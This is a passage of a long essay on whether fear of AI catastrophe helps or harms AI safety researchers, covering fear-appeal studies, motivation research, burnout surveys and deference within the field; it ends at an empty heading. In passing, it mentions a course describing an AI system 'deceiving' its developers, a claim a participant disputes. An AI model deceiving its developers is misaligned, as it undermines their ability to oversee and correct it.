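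This is a problem for urgency in AI safety, because a credible plan is the hardest thing for the field to offer. Health campaigns can tell people that a vaccine works, but AI safety recruiters can't honestly make a similar claim while researchers disagree so strongly about which approaches will work. Programmes can still offer assurance on a smaller scale. For example, a fellow can find out within a week whether her test detects a model that is lying, even though she can't know whether her project will help to prevent a catastrophe.

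Making the message more frightening might not help either. In the 21 samples that compared them, high and moderate levels of depicted fear had no measurably different effect. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference in either direction, but it doesn't support the idea that a bleaker talk will produce more committed people.

These findings are all about frightening messages, and only 71 of the 248 samples measured whether people felt afraid. Nearly all the experiments were about health or safety. The closest to AI risk were 13 samples on the environment and society, which gave an average effect of 0.24. Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, from 2021, describes a dispute at least half a century old, in which opponents say that frightened people become defensive. Much of the newer work doesn't settle the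 dispute. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most published since 2020, but only one measured whether people got vaccinated. That experiment tested a tetanus flipchart with and without a frightening message and found no difference in uptake.

### Wanting to help and liking the work

Psychologists who study motivation at work distinguish prosocial motivation, the wish to benefit other people, from intrinsic motivation, the enjoyment of the work itself. An AI safety researcher who thinks that millions of lives are at risk may have strong prosocial motivation but little intrinsic motivation.

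In 2008 the organisational psychologist Adam Grant published two field studies on how the wish to help combines with enjoyment of the work. The first counted the overtime hours of 58 firefighters, and the second followed 140 paid fundraising callers. In both, the wish to help predicted persistence or performance more strongly among people who also enjoyed the job. Callers who scored high on both motives raised more money a month later, mainly because they made more calls.

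This is the best support found so far for combining urgency with interest. It also suggests that a wish to help may do much less for someone who dislikes the work. But the samples were small, and Grant measured the motives by questionnaire instead of changing them, so the explanation may be that people who are good at a job both enjoy it more and do more of it.

Grant and Berry (2011) suggested why the combination might matter in creative work, based on two more field studies and a laboratory experiment. They concluded that people who want to help others are more likely to take those people's perspective, which steers their interest towards ideas that are useful as well as new. In AI safety, a mathematician who enjoys any hard proof might choose the one that would help somebody check a real system. However, the finding is about the kind of ideas people have and doesn't show that they keep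 working for longer.

One result favours a stronger view of urgency. A field study of factory workers in Mexico, which measured their output daily, found that wanting to support their families could make up for some of the enjoyment missing from their work. Concern for humanity might carry a safety researcher through dull work in the same way, but she would lack two advantages of the factory worker, who can see that her wages feed her children and can count what she has produced at the end of each day.

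Seeing the benefit of their work seems to help people persist. *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment at a fundraising organisation in which some callers met a person their work had helped, others read and discussed a letter from that person, and a third group had no contact. A month later, the callers who had met the person were persisting more and performing better than both other groups. Unlike the 2008 studies of firefighters and callers, this one changed what people experienced, so it gives better evidence of cause.

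Nobody can introduce AI safety researchers to a person who survived because a catastrophe didn't happen, so they usually get articles and talks about what is at stake instead. Researchers who work on harms that already occur, such as fraud with cloned voices, could meet a victim or someone whom a new safeguard protected. Such a meeting might renew a tired researcher's motivation better than another forecast of disaster, although no one appears to have tested this in an experiment.

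None of these studies is about dread. Wanting to help others is a different motive from wanting to escape a disaster, even though both can make time feel short. Psychologists call acting to reach a good outcome approach motivation, and acting to escape a bad one avoidance motivation. A reader of Ngo's series thought that these closely matched excitement and fear as Ngo describes them, and cited a 2014 paper by Roskes and colleagues for the claim that too much avoidance motivation lowers wellbeing and performance in the long run. The reader then withdrew the reference as a poor one and recommended a 2019 overview by Scholer and colleagues, which also discusses when avoidance motivation is useful or even superior.

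One difficulty with avoidance as a motive over a long career is that its goal can never be completed. Someone who wants to build a working test for deception can finish it, enjoy having finished and start something else, but someone whose only aim is to keep AI from destroying the world cannot. The wish to avoid a disaster may be exactly the right motive for a short task with a clear end, such as checking a system for faults the night before its release.

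### Who turns up and who stays

Commitment may also depend less on private motives than either side assumes. For the 1964 Freedom Summer project, civil rights organisations recruited volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to register Black voters in Mississippi. Three of the project's workers were murdered near the start. The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the application forms, on which applicants had explained why they wanted to go. He compared about 700 people who went with more than 200 who were accepted but withdrew.

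The applications to the 1964 Freedom Summer project come closer than anything in AI safety to a record of motives at entry. Judging by those applications, the people who withdrew had been about as committed to the cause as those who went. The volunteers belonged to more political organisations, had done more civil rights work and, above all, had closer ties to other people who were going. When the sociologist Doug McAdam tracked down many of the applicants some twenty years later, the former volunteers were still the more politically active group.

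Some of that difference must come from who went, since the volunteers had been more active before the summer. Freedom Summer was also very different from AI safety work. It lasted a few months, the volunteers could see the people they were helping, and the injustice was not in doubt. But comparing the applicants who went with those who didn't suggests that strong belief in a cause, which nearly all of them had, is a poor guide to who will act on it.

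In research on volunteer firefighters, being invited, wanting to make friends or hoping to help one's career mattered more for the decision to join than for how much time people gave afterwards. If AI safety is similar, whether someone applies for a fellowship out of dread or curiosity may be a poor predictor of their effort two years later. Researchers studying recruits would then need to ask whom they already know in the field, because a frightened student with three friends on the same programme may well outlast a calm one who arrives alone.

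## Whether fear leads to burnout

A researcher with friends in the field may stay in her job even if she is unwell. Critics of fear-based recruiting think dread wears people out whether or not they leave. People who dread a catastrophe, they argue, become constantly alert to signs of it, which makes it hard to stop thinking about work in the evening. When they do stop, they feel guilty because they believe lives may depend on the time they took off. So they recover poorly, and after months of this they are exhausted.

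Each step is plausible, but a person can drop out of the sequence at any point. Someone may read about AI risk with dread all day and forget about it over dinner, or feel guilty throughout a holiday and still come back rested. If each of the five steps from dread to exhaustion happened to 70% of the people who reached the one before (an invented figure), only about 17% of frightened people would become exhausted this way. Evidence that guilt or poor sleep is common in AI safety therefore doesn't show that fear often leads to burnout.

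### The survey of people in high-impact causes

The best available figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg described in his interview with 80,000 Hours. His team questioned people working on existential risk, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Some questions were optional and some people quit partway, so between about 60 and 110 people answered each one. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had done this work for less than ten years.

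Respondents chose from a list the psychological difficulties they faced in their work, and the median respondent chose six. The most common was difficulty switching off (68%), followed by impostor syndrome, a private fear of not being good enough for one's position (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). About half (52%) said such difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. However, very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression.

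The burnout figure counts anyone who reported some experience of burnout, which Greenberg says can mean a loss of motivation or feeling too stressed to function. It could include both someone who had a few bad months three years ago and someone who is severely burned out now.

The survey also can't show that fear caused the burnout. It had no comparison group, such as people of the same age in other demanding jobs. Greenberg gave no separate results for AI safety, so the percentages include animal welfare workers, whose burnout may come from thinking about animal slaughter. The survey didn't ask about motives either, so burned-out respondents may have entered their field out of fear, curiosity or compassion.

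The item on the list that comes close to measuring dread is fear of death, whether one's own or other people's, and only 22% of respondents chose it. Even if all of them had also burned out, they would account for little more than a third of the burnout cases, so most burned-out respondents did not report fear of death. Dread could still play a larger part than this, because people who dread a catastrophe might have ticked "anxiety or worry" instead.

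### From alertness to exhaustion

*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a forum post by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes the constant alertness well. One client is a scientist at an AI lab whose work has taken over his life and who constantly checks what prominent safety figures are posting. Another is afraid partly because she can't tell whether she has one year left or five. The therapist changed details to keep the clients anonymous. The cases illustrate a pattern, but they can't show how common it is.

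The frightened woman had been seeing a different therapist, who treated her fear as irrational and made her more anxious. Greenberg would expect this. Therapists often ask anxious people to weigh the evidence for a worry, which helps someone who thinks a friend no longer likes them because of an unanswered text. It doesn't help a researcher who has studied the evidence on AI and still thinks the danger is real. Fear of AI may last longer than other fears partly because a standard treatment isn't suited to it.

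In her introduction to the interview, Rodriguez (2026) calls fear an alarm that prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and says they can't live in it productively for months or years. Greenberg adds that constant vigilance can even upset digestion. He compares researchers to Olympic athletes, who take days off because they want to win. The comparison is sensible, but neither offers measurements of researchers who have spent years afraid.

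Trouble switching off has better support, since it was the most common complaint in the survey, but fear is only one possible cause. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked on visits to the San Francisco Bay Area that he couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI, even at social events. A researcher in a shared house there would hear the same conversations whether motivated by fear or curiosity. A senior programme manager in the field has suggested a cause closer to fear, that the moral stakes always give people another reason to keep working. On this view, burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because they never feel entitled to stop.

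One respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that, because the world's need has no real limit, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives." Part of Rodriguez once believed that working 80 hours a week was the most moral way to live, and she had to grieve for that idea when she decided to have a child. This sort of guilt comes from believing that an extra hour of work might save lives, and a calm person can believe that too. The theorist who puts the risk at 40% and sleeps well might still feel bad about taking a two-week holiday. Status can add to the guilt. Greenberg thinks that when a community admires hard work, its members may compete to push themselves hardest, even past the point where anyone admires them for it.

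Alertness and guilt could both interfere with recovery. Greenberg points out that people often open social media to unwind but end up reading alarming news about AI, so they finish their break more tense than they began. His survey didn't measure how well people recovered, and the most useful evidence on recovery comes from outside AI safety.

Lo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy*, surveyed 117 postdoctoral researchers in Massachusetts. Those who felt in control of the boundary between work and private life tended to report better life balance, and those with better balance had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. About 39% of the sample had symptoms of anxiety. For a postdoc at that average risk, scoring one point higher on the five-point balance scale would correspond to a risk of about 26%. But the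 survey measured everything at once, so anxiety may have worsened their life balance rather than the reverse. It also didn't measure burnout or fear of anything in particular.

Therapists told Rodriguez that burnout becomes more common the longer people work on these problems, and often comes in cycles of intense work and collapse. One respondent described swinging between frantic, anxious overwork and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". This is the most direct account found so far of one person's anxiety turning into exhaustion, though the anxiety may have been about AI, keeping a job, or both.

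The chain from fear to burnout doesn't fit the respondents whose anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. The form had no option for reporting improvement, so a frightened recruit helped by the work would have looked the same in the results as a calm recruit unaffected by it.

### Lack of hope

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. On this view, someone who works on a plan they don't believe in, and expects to die if it fails, will be miserable however short their hours are. The writer has known many people who took weeks or months off and came back to the same problem, which suggests they weren't only tired.

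Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, so the writer suggests some ways to tell which came first. Depressed people tend to feel hopeless about most plans, so if someone feels hopeless only about AI safety, the hopelessness is more likely to have caused the depression. If a researcher has put low odds on success for years and was well for most of that time, those odds probably don't explain why she is unwell now.

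Greenberg's survey gives this explanation limited support. Only 29% of respondents ticked an item that combined depression with hopelessness, while 59% ticked burnout, so at least half of the people with burnout did not tick the hopelessness item. "Usually" therefore seems too strong. But people without hope are probably more likely to have left the field or ignored a survey about it, and someone can lose faith in their own project without calling themselves hopeless.

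Fear and lack of hope overlap, since someone who is frightened and sees no credible plan is close to despair, but they would lead to burnout in different circumstances. If fear alone is enough to exhaust people, the biology student who entered the field because he was afraid would struggle on any project. If lack of hope is the cause, he would cope while his experiments were promising and struggle when they weren't. A fellowship could investigate this by asking its fellows every month how frightened they are and how likely they think their project is to help, then checking which answer changed before people burned out.

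The lack-of-hope explanation does favour curiosity in one respect. The forum writer advises people to choose work they enjoy, so that they will at least have had a good time if it fails. A curiosity-driven researcher can still enjoy the work when the odds look poor, unlike someone who cares only about the outcome.

Rodriguez copes with the poor odds by thinking about the futures in which the problem can be solved and treating her work as a contribution to them. Greenberg says that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. Both points are reasonable, but they address people who think success is impossible. Another researcher may think the field could well succeed but that her own two years of work won't have contributed anything. She needs a better project, or a colleague who will tell her honestly whether her work is useful.

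### Bad management

Ordinary bad jobs burn people out too. One reader of Anna Salamon's essay on emergencies wrote that the people who came to mind had burned out because they were under a lot of pressure with little power or support, or because they had counted on a community that turned out not to be there, and not because of private dread. Salamon liked the observation and added that she had heard people use the emergency to justify leaving bad conditions in place, on the grounds that managers had no time to improve them.

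A leader's urgency may exhaust people who don't feel it themselves. For example, a director who thinks the world has three years left might never make time to meet his staff. His cheerful junior researcher, who joined because she enjoys the puzzles, spends a week guessing what he wants, runs the wrong analysis and redoes it over the weekend. After a year of this, she burns out and he doesn't. A survey that compared each person's fear with their own burnout would find burnout only in the calmer of the two, and would miss that his fear contributed to it.

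In one account from the Generator Residency, a 2026 programme for AI safety generalists, several residents were surprised by how poorly some of the senior people they worked with communicated. Expectations weren't always clear, and work that wasn't urgent slipped. Some of the same people were remarkably effective in a crisis. The resident who described this wondered whether a field with such high stakes rewards people for rushing to emergencies and undervalues dull habits such as giving useful feedback. It was an intense programme in a single building, so other workplaces may be better.

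More evidence about supervisors comes from universities. Chemistry World's *Supervisors can make or break wellbeing of early-career researchers, survey finds* describes a survey, not yet peer reviewed, in which 76% of more than 2,600 researchers in 65 countries said their supervisor had a moderate to severe impact on their mental health. In the Massachusetts sample, postdocs who could decide how to do their work also reported a better life balance. According to OSHwiki's *Researchers and psychosocial risks*, a page from the European Union's workplace safety agency, reviews of academics' mental health mostly name high workload as the main factor. The page also mentions isolation, which it traces partly to a lack of good supervision. Researchers can face all of these hazards without being afraid of the future.

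### Short contracts and the comparison with academia

In summer 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum used Greenberg's figures to argue that poor mental health was a large and neglected problem in AI safety. Its writer asked an AI model to estimate how much of the field's output was being lost as a result and got a figure of 6% to 7%, with a likely range of 3% to 13%. The writer guessed that the real loss was larger. The estimate is rough at best, since nobody has measured the field's output or how far distress reduces it.

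In the discussion below the post, Zsolt Kelly Bene questioned whether work on existential risk is unusually harmful. Bene used a chatbot to collect figures on early-career academics, and many were similar to Greenberg's. Bene suggested that people in AI safety may be drawn to the idea that they suffer because their work is so important, since it flatters them. A more ordinary possibility is that the field has copied the long hours, perfectionism and competition for status that make universities stressful.

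The chatbot's figures are only partly reliable. Nature's 2020 poll did find that 51% of more than 7,600 postdocs had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns, but it ran in June and July, early in the pandemic, and the respondents chose to take part. Bene's list also credited the poll with finding that 39.3% of postdocs had symptoms of anxiety and 26.5% had symptoms of depression. Those numbers come from the 117 postdocs in Massachusetts, who answered two short questions on each condition. The chatbot may have confused the two sources because Lo and colleagues quote Nature's 51% in their introduction.

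The list also included lower estimates for doctoral students, 24% with symptoms of depression and 17% with symptoms of anxiety, and cited a meta-analysis of nine studies for both. The depression estimate actually pools 16 studies of more than 23,000 students. These studies differ so much that the average could plausibly be anywhere between 18% and 31%.

*Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues, June 2026), a much larger meta-analysis, provides better evidence. It covers 148 studies and nearly 140,000 doctoral students and postdocs, according to Optics and Photonics News' *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia?* About 30% had elevated symptoms of depression, and about 30% had elevated symptoms of anxiety. Depressive symptoms were two to three times as common as in the general population of the same age, and anxiety symptoms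 were three to five times as common.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had trouble switching off after work | 78% of 6,320 doctoral students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian doctoral students often had impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% chose "anxiety or worry" | 39% had symptoms in the sample of Lo and colleagues, and 30% in the studies pooled by Dreisörner and colleagues |
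| Depression | 29% chose depression or hopelessness | 27% and 30% in the same two sources |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of the postdocs polled by Nature had considered leaving over mental health |

The figures in almost every row measure different things. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than scoring above a threshold on a symptom questionnaire, so the gap between 54% and 30% means little. Greenberg's remark that very few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder is closer to what the academic studies measured, and taken at face value it would suggest his respondents were in better mental health than young academics. But he gave no percentage, and elevated symptoms are not the same as a disorder.

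Young academics in subjects unrelated to human survival report heavy strain, so people can be under heavy strain without fearing extinction. The comparison can't show whether dread adds to the strain in AI safety. *Knowing too much alone*, a forum post about distress among people who work on AI risk, relies mostly on an analogy with another group, and its writer had seen no study of the question.

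Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from Bene's figures. Academia is notorious for bad pay, too many PhDs and too few secure jobs, the reader argued, while AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the prospect of catastrophe may be adding to their distress.

Bene answered that much of the AI safety workforce isn't secure. Fellowships often last nine to twelve weeks, or three to five months, after which fellows have to apply for an extension, a grant, a job or another fellowship. Postdocs are insecure too, but their funding usually lasts a year or more at a time. Bene couldn't find a census of how many people in the field have permanent jobs. The available evidence is indirect, such as a dataset of 647 fellowship alumni in which about a fifth had done more than one such fellowship.

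Several sources from academia name insecure work as a cause of distress, but none isolates its effect. Nature blamed postdocs' anxiety partly on years of short contracts. Voxweb's *A quarter of academics experience symptoms of depression or anxiety* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 Dutch academics. The society of young researchers that ran it blamed the symptoms on temporary contracts, publication pressure and a lack of social safety. People on temporary contracts are also younger and newer to the work, so their contracts may not fully explain their distress.

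A comparison within AI safety would be more informative. If job insecurity is the main burden, a fellow with six weeks left on her stipend should be much more strained than a permanent employee of a well-funded organisation. If the main burden is the prospect of catastrophe, they should be about equally strained. Greenberg's team could check this if it asked about contracts, but he reported no breakdown by contract type.

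Fear could also lead to burnout by pushing people into insecure work. Someone who thinks there are only a few years left may give up a permanent job for a three-month fellowship that a more relaxed person would turn down. If she then burns out because she can't pay her rent, her fear has contributed to the burnout even though she never lost sleep over AI. Better funding between fellowships would protect her without changing her beliefs about the risk.

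### Caring about the cause without burning out

A third participant in the forum discussion pointed out that stress and commitment may have the same source. People change careers and work hard because they believe a catastrophe is possible and too few others are trying to prevent it, and that belief also makes them anxious. Persuading them that the stakes are lower would relieve the stress but also reduce their effort.

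The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes harmonious passion, in which people pursue an activity freely and have room for other things, from obsessive passion, in which they feel compelled to pursue it and it crowds other things out. Suppose two researchers hold the same beliefs about AI and care equally about preventing a catastrophe, but one plays in a string quartet every Thursday while the other keeps promising to play and cancelling. On Vallerand's model, the one who cancels is more likely to burn out.

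No survey found so far has measured the two kinds of passion among AI safety researchers. The trouble with switching off and the guilt in Greenberg's survey both sound like obsessive passion, but an employee with no passion for the work could also have trouble switching off if a manager sends messages at eleven at night. Greenberg's explanation resembles Vallerand's distinction. He thinks people value several things for their own sake, such as friendship, pleasure and reducing suffering, and that the longer they neglect one, the more strongly they feel drawn to it. He considers this one of the causes of burnout.

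Greenberg also borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel" from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel is harsh self-criticism, which often produces results but does a lot of psychological harm. Clean fuel is any motive that doesn't do that harm, which for some people might be excitement about a project or the company of a collaborator. This idea is looser than Vallerand's, and Greenberg cites no study of whether people who switch from dirty to clean fuel burn out less.

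Greenberg's example of a seriously ill patient answers the worry that people can stay calm only if they believe the stakes are lower. The patient accepts that she will probably die within the year and does everything she can to improve her chances. She no longer spends energy denying the diagnosis, but she hasn't persuaded herself that the illness is mild either. A researcher could accept the danger from AI in the same way and work just as hard. Some people may manage this more easily than others, and acceptance could turn into resignation in someone already losing hope.

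When Greenberg's team asked respondents what they would tell a newcomer, many recommended working at a sustainable pace, having friends outside the field, and acting on the first signs of trouble, such as bad sleep or falling motivation. Therapy, medication and talking to friends and family seemed most helpful among those who had tried them, though people choose their remedies and may credit them with a recovery that would have come anyway. Most of this advice would be as useful to a tired researcher motivated by curiosity as to one motivated by fear.

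Curiosity can become obsessive too. The mathematics student who joined to learn how a neural network stores a fact could work on the question every night for two years, stop seeing her friends and collapse. The biology student who joined out of dread might have a choir, a good manager and a three-year contract, and would then probably be less likely to burn out.

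## Whether fear leads to deference

A researcher can be rested, well managed and fond of her job and still take most of her opinions from other people. Critics say that fear makes this more likely, and it could do so in three ways. A recruit who thinks only a few years are left may feel he has no time to work out his own view, so he adopts somebody else's. A frightened recruit may seek reassurance by following someone who seems to know what is coming. And a recruit who has left a career and moved to a new city may depend on one community for work, housing and friends, which makes it risky to disagree with anyone in it.

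Fearful recruits might defer because they want reassurance, are short of time, or depend on the community, but only the first reason requires fear. Calm people can also feel that the work is urgent, and every newcomer to a large subject is short of time. Anyone who moves to Berkeley for a fellowship depends on the community, including a student who came for the mathematics. Fear could still add to that dependence, for instance by making someone readier to quit a secure job. But finding a lot of deference in AI safety would not be enough to show that fear causes it.

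### Trusting experts and copying them

Most deference is sensible. Patients are right to trust a pharmacist about which drugs not to combine instead of running their own trials. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggests that before deferring to someone, you ask why their opinions should be more accurate than yours, how hard they have thought about the question, and whether they would find out if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with most algebraic geometers, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work. He would also trust a mathematics professor about a theorem but not about the best way to teach it.

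By these standards, experienced AI safety researchers deserve a good deal of trust about whether an experiment worked, but less about how likely a catastrophe is, because they get hardly any feedback on those estimates.

Deference is bad when someone copies a conclusion without good reason to trust its source, and then presents it as their own or keeps quiet about their doubts. They may end up wrong, and they mislead everyone else about how many people have examined the question.

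Suppose ten researchers have to judge whether a new test will catch models that lie. Before anyone looks into it, yes and no are equally likely, and each researcher who works on the question has a 70% chance of getting it right. If all ten work independently, they will all be right about 2.8% of the time and all wrong about 0.0006% of the time. So if they all say yes, the answer is almost certainly yes. If one of them works on the question and the other nine copy her answer, they will always agree but be right only 70% of the time, the same as she would be alone.

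An observer who hears ten people say yes has reason to suspect copying, because copiers always agree and independent researchers rarely would. If she started out thinking copying and independence equally likely, she should now be about 97% sure that the ten are copiers, and only 71% sure that the answer is yes. She could be more confident in the answer if ten researchers she knew to be independent had split seven to three, because the majority would then be right about 97% of the time.

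Real researchers fall somewhere between the two cases, since even those who think for themselves read the same posts and can share the same mistakes. In the example, the nine mislead the observer mainly by concealing their deference. If they had said whom they were following, she would have counted one opinion instead of ten.

People can end up copying one another's views without anyone deciding to. Nanda imagines working on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has doubts about Alice, but he is impressed that two people believe in the problem, so he joins them. Charlie then sees three believers, although only Alice has assessed the reasons. Some people in the field try to prevent this by saying where their estimates come from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post about forecasts of when AI will reach human level, offers sample sentences,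 including one that admits to having no view and not knowing whom to trust. *Broad Timelines* explains that its author usually gives probabilities close to those he or she would hold without adjusting for other people's opinions, but after so many conversations finds the adjusted and unadjusted views hard to separate.

### Too little time to think

Nanda compares forming a view of AI risk to doing a doctorate, which takes several years and usually deals with an easier question. He was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research. A newcomer therefore has to start by trusting somebody, whether or not she is afraid.

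He also gives the best defence of doing so. He says it isn't hard to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, especially if he averages the views of several. An engineer or research assistant can do excellent work by finding someone trustworthy and following their advice. Even a researcher may do better by adopting one person's outlook. In his example, ten good researchers believe ten different things and a newcomer has no way to choose between them. She should give each a 10% chance of being right, but she will get more done by picking one at random and committing to that person's research than by dividing her effort.

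This defence works for a whole field only if newcomers pick different people to follow. Suppose just one of the ten research programmes is right. If ten newcomers each choose a programme at random, the chance that at least one works on the right one is 65%. If they all follow the same person, the chance is 10%, unless that person is more likely than the others to be right.

Many people defer to the same few. In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked 91 forum users whom they deferred to most on when advanced AI would arrive, and each could name three sources. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that the two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster then associated with Open Philanthropy. Each was at least twice as common as any answer outside these two. Four other people formed a middle group, and two of them held views that rested on assumptions similar to Cotra's.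 The respondents chose to take part and were not asked whether they were afraid, so the survey shows that deference was concentrated but not why.

It probably also understates deference, because people in this community like to be seen thinking for themselves. One participant suspected they had claimed an independent view, though they could not remember doing so. They wrote that they had really been confused and had picked up beliefs from the people around them. In the discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke agreed with a reader that people who are given technical reasons for a forecast may use them as an excuse to trust whoever gave them. He said he had often done something like this.

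The pressure to be independent can do harm too. Nanda, who describes himself as anxious and bad at handling uncertainty, was advised to form his own view. He thought this meant he had to work out, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. He found this overwhelming and nearly gave up on the field. His anxiety was about making the wrong choice, not about catastrophe, but it paralyzed him instead of making him defer to a leader. He recovered partly by trying several internships and accepting that he could work while relying on others for much of what he believed.

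### Frightened people and leaders

Psychologists working on terror management theory have tested whether thoughts of death make people more inclined to follow a leader. The theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to beliefs and groups that make their lives seem significant. In *Fatal Attraction* (Cohen, Solomon and colleagues, 2004), 190 participants thought about either their own death or a control topic, then read statements by three fictional candidates for governor. The charismatic candidate told citizens that they were part of a special state and nation, the second promised a detailed plan, and the third said that every individual could make a difference.

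Pyszczynski, Solomon and Greenberg, three of the experimenters, report in an article with the same title that only four of the 95 people in the control group voted for the charismatic candidate. After a reminder of death, 31 did. The charismatic candidate took nearly all the extra votes from the candidate who encouraged people to take an active part, while support for the planner stayed the same. If frightened recruits behave like this, they will be drawn to someone who makes them feel chosen for a great mission and away from the supervisor who asks what they think, and a researcher with a careful technical plan would gain no followers.

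Other experiments found a similar pattern with a real politician. In one study from *Deliver us from Evil*, by Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2004), thoughts of death and of the September 11 attacks both raised support for President George W. Bush among liberals as well as conservatives. Sterling, Jost and Shrout, in *Mortality Salience, System Justification, and Candidate Evaluations*, report that researchers disagreed about the reason, with some thinking that threat makes people favour charismatic leaders and others that it makes them more conservative. Kosloff, Greenberg and colleagues (2010), in *The effects of mortality salience on political preferences*, found that reminders of death raised people's liking only for charismatic candidates who shared their politics. On that evidence, fear would strengthen a recruit's attachment to figures he already agrees with, and might have little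 effect on someone who has no opinion about AI yet.

These experiments also probably don't study fear in the ordinary sense. Pyszczynski and colleagues write that reminders of death do not change how people consciously feel, and that they have the strongest effects after a delay, once people have stopped thinking about death. By contrast, the biology student who sleeps badly for a month because of a scenario about AI feels afraid and keeps thinking about the threat.

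The theory has also done badly in replications. Twenty-one laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project tested more than 2,000 people to repeat a 1994 study in which reminders of death had made people defend their view of the world more strongly. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* analysed the results in many different ways and mostly found evidence against the effect. The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* allowed that the effect might appear only in certain political climates or after a disaster, but said that the field now needed a convincing demonstration of it. *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported more failures.

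*Registered Replication Report* (2025), a test with 3,447 participants across 22 laboratories, did confirm one part of the theory, that a reminder of death brings death-related thoughts to mind. This is only the first step in the supposed process. None of these replications tested which leader people then choose, so they don't contradict the 2004 voting result. But that result comes from a single experiment with invented politicians, and other laboratories have struggled to find the central effect of the theory behind it. It is weak support for the idea that dread of AI sends people looking for gurus.

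### Needing the community's approval

The claim that fear of other people leads to deference has better support, at least from first-person accounts. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen describes years of trying to understand why her friends worried about AI. She was a data scientist with a master's degree in machine learning who helped to run the effective altruism group in Finland. At first she avoided the question by saying that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to help, and then that other risks seemed more likely. People in high-impact causes often feel like impostors, which makes the second excuse easy to believe.

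In 2021 she read two of the standard books, and later took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. During discussions she noticed she had switched into a mode she calls "me but AI safety compatible", in which she used the right slang, mentioned what she had read and talked about what "we" should work on. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. She learned things this way, but found that this changed only the opinions of the person she was pretending to be, not her own intuitions.

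Others on the course may have thought Hyvärinen broadly agreed, but she had not adopted the conclusion at all. Her case therefore involves the concealment found in bad deference but not the copying.

She once texted a friend that she might be scared but didn't know of what. Writing the essay helped her work out what it was. If AI risk was as important as her friends thought, nearly everyone who had taught her or worked with her on AI was wrong. If it wasn't, a movement she loved had made a huge mistake, and she would have to choose between hiding her opinion and losing people's cooperation. She feared either answer, and what her friends would think of her, much more than she feared AI. She eventually asked them whether they would still be her friends if she stopped looking into the question and assumed that AI safety was unimportant. After a few hours of discussion it turned out they would,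 and she decided that the demand for a coherent opinion had come mostly from herself.

Meanwhile, people in her group had been deferring to her. One told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she did, and she knew about AI. She had not yet finished either of the books. People can copy scepticism as well as alarm, and the person they were copying here was not frightened.

The essay also shows how hiding disagreement can delay corrections. Hyvärinen complained that the course described an AI system as "deceiving" its developers when, in her view, the people rating its behaviour had made mistakes. The course's designer read her complaint and replaced the passage with a more careful one. As far as Hyvärinen's account shows, she had not got the passage changed while taking the course.

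Hyvärinen had a job outside the field and a few friends to reassure her. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area lack that distance from the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which colleagues, close friends and partners overlap, and a small circle of donors pays for much of the research and training. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. A fellow who thinks a prominent researcher's project is pointless may keep quiet without being threatened, because that researcher may also be a future employer, a friend of her housemate and an adviser to whoever will decide on her next grant.

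People inside this network told Transformer that it generally handles conflicts of interest in good faith and that its closeness makes it efficient. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research team, finds it much easier to assess someone he already knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. They are right about speed, but a newcomer who hears from the same few people at work and at dinner will find it hard to tell whether those people formed their opinions independently.

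Some of this influence is unintentional. The 2026 account of the Generator Residency gives an example that doesn't involve fear. A colleague was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of the people around him in AI safety, and someone else could tell from these whom he had been spending time with. The resident who told the story acknowledged that people imitate their friends everywhere. Picking up someone's gestures also doesn't mean adopting their opinions. But the resident thought that a summer there had changed which career choices seemed reasonable, and probably other things that had gone unnoticed.

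### Curious newcomers follow the crowd too

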